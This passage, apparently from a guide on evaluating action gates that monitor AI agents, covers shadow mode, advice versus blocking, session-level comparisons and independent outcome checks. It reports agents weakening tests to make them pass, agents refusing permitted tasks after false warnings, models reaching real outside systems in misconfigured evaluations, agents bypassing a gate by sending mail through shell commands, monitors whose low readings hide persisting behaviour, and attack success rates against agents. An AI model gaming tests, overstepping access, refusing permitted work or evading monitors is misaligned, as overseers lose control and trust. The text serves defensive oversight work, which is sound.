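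During shadow mode, the user's existing protection, such as a person who approves each email, has to stay in place. The log predicts the effect of blocking only up to the first action in each session that the gate would have stopped, because a real block might have changed what the agent did next.

There is some evidence that advice can change behaviour. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 pieces of guidance, such as not to weaken a test to make it pass. They gave Claude Code the relevant guidance before each instruction but intercepted nothing. On 100 new tasks, each with a planted trap, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and successful completion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. These results are only indirect evidence for the advice stage, because the guidance was general and not a verdict on a particular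 action. Xia's optional condition provides more direct evidence, because the agents received verdicts and could ignore them.

More than a quarter of Dai and Wang's guided runs still went wrong, so advice should not replace blocking where the harm is serious. Dai and Wang also name excessive refusal as the main limitation of their approach, and a false warning from a gate might likewise make an agent abandon a permitted task. At this stage, it seems sensible to use simulated tools or actions that are easy to undo.

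The blocking stage needs a comparison with similar sessions in which the gate doesn't block. Randomly assigning whole sessions works better than assigning individual actions, because a block affects the rest of the session. If 2% of sessions end in a violation without the gate and 0.5% with it, the operator needs about 860 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Running the same tasks with and without the gate, as Reddy and colleagues did, usually reduces the number of sessions needed.

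If a violation would do real harm without the gate, the comparison has to run on copies of the systems, and the operator must check that the copies are isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had reached the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

At every stage, the operator also needs a measure of outcomes that doesn't depend on the gate. For payments, someone can compare the bank statement with the supplier register at the end of each day. For emails, reviewers can read a random sample of what the mail server sent, without seeing the gate's verdicts. Developers also need an independent measure if they train the agent against a monitor, because Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that a very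 low reading need not mean the unwanted behaviour has gone.

Checking the mail server also reveals actions that bypassed the gate. Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate never lets through a call that its formal rules forbid, but the proof assumes that every consequential call passes through the gate and that the facts it reads are true. If the email assistant can also run commands, it may be able to send a message without using the email tool, and that message would not appear in the gate's log.

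The outcome measure has to include completed work as well as violations. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues' gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers had given the agents read-only permission, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. An operator might accept that drop for an assistant that only answers questions, but not for one whose job is to pay suppliers.

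Before blocking begins, the operator should write down the smallest acceptable fall in violations and the largest acceptable loss of completed work. If the gate fails on either, it goes back to shadow mode while someone finds out why. If it passes, the operator can extend it to all sessions, but then no ungated sessions remain for comparison. The operator can instead send planted violations through a sealed copy of the system, and should continue the daily check of bank statements and sent emails.
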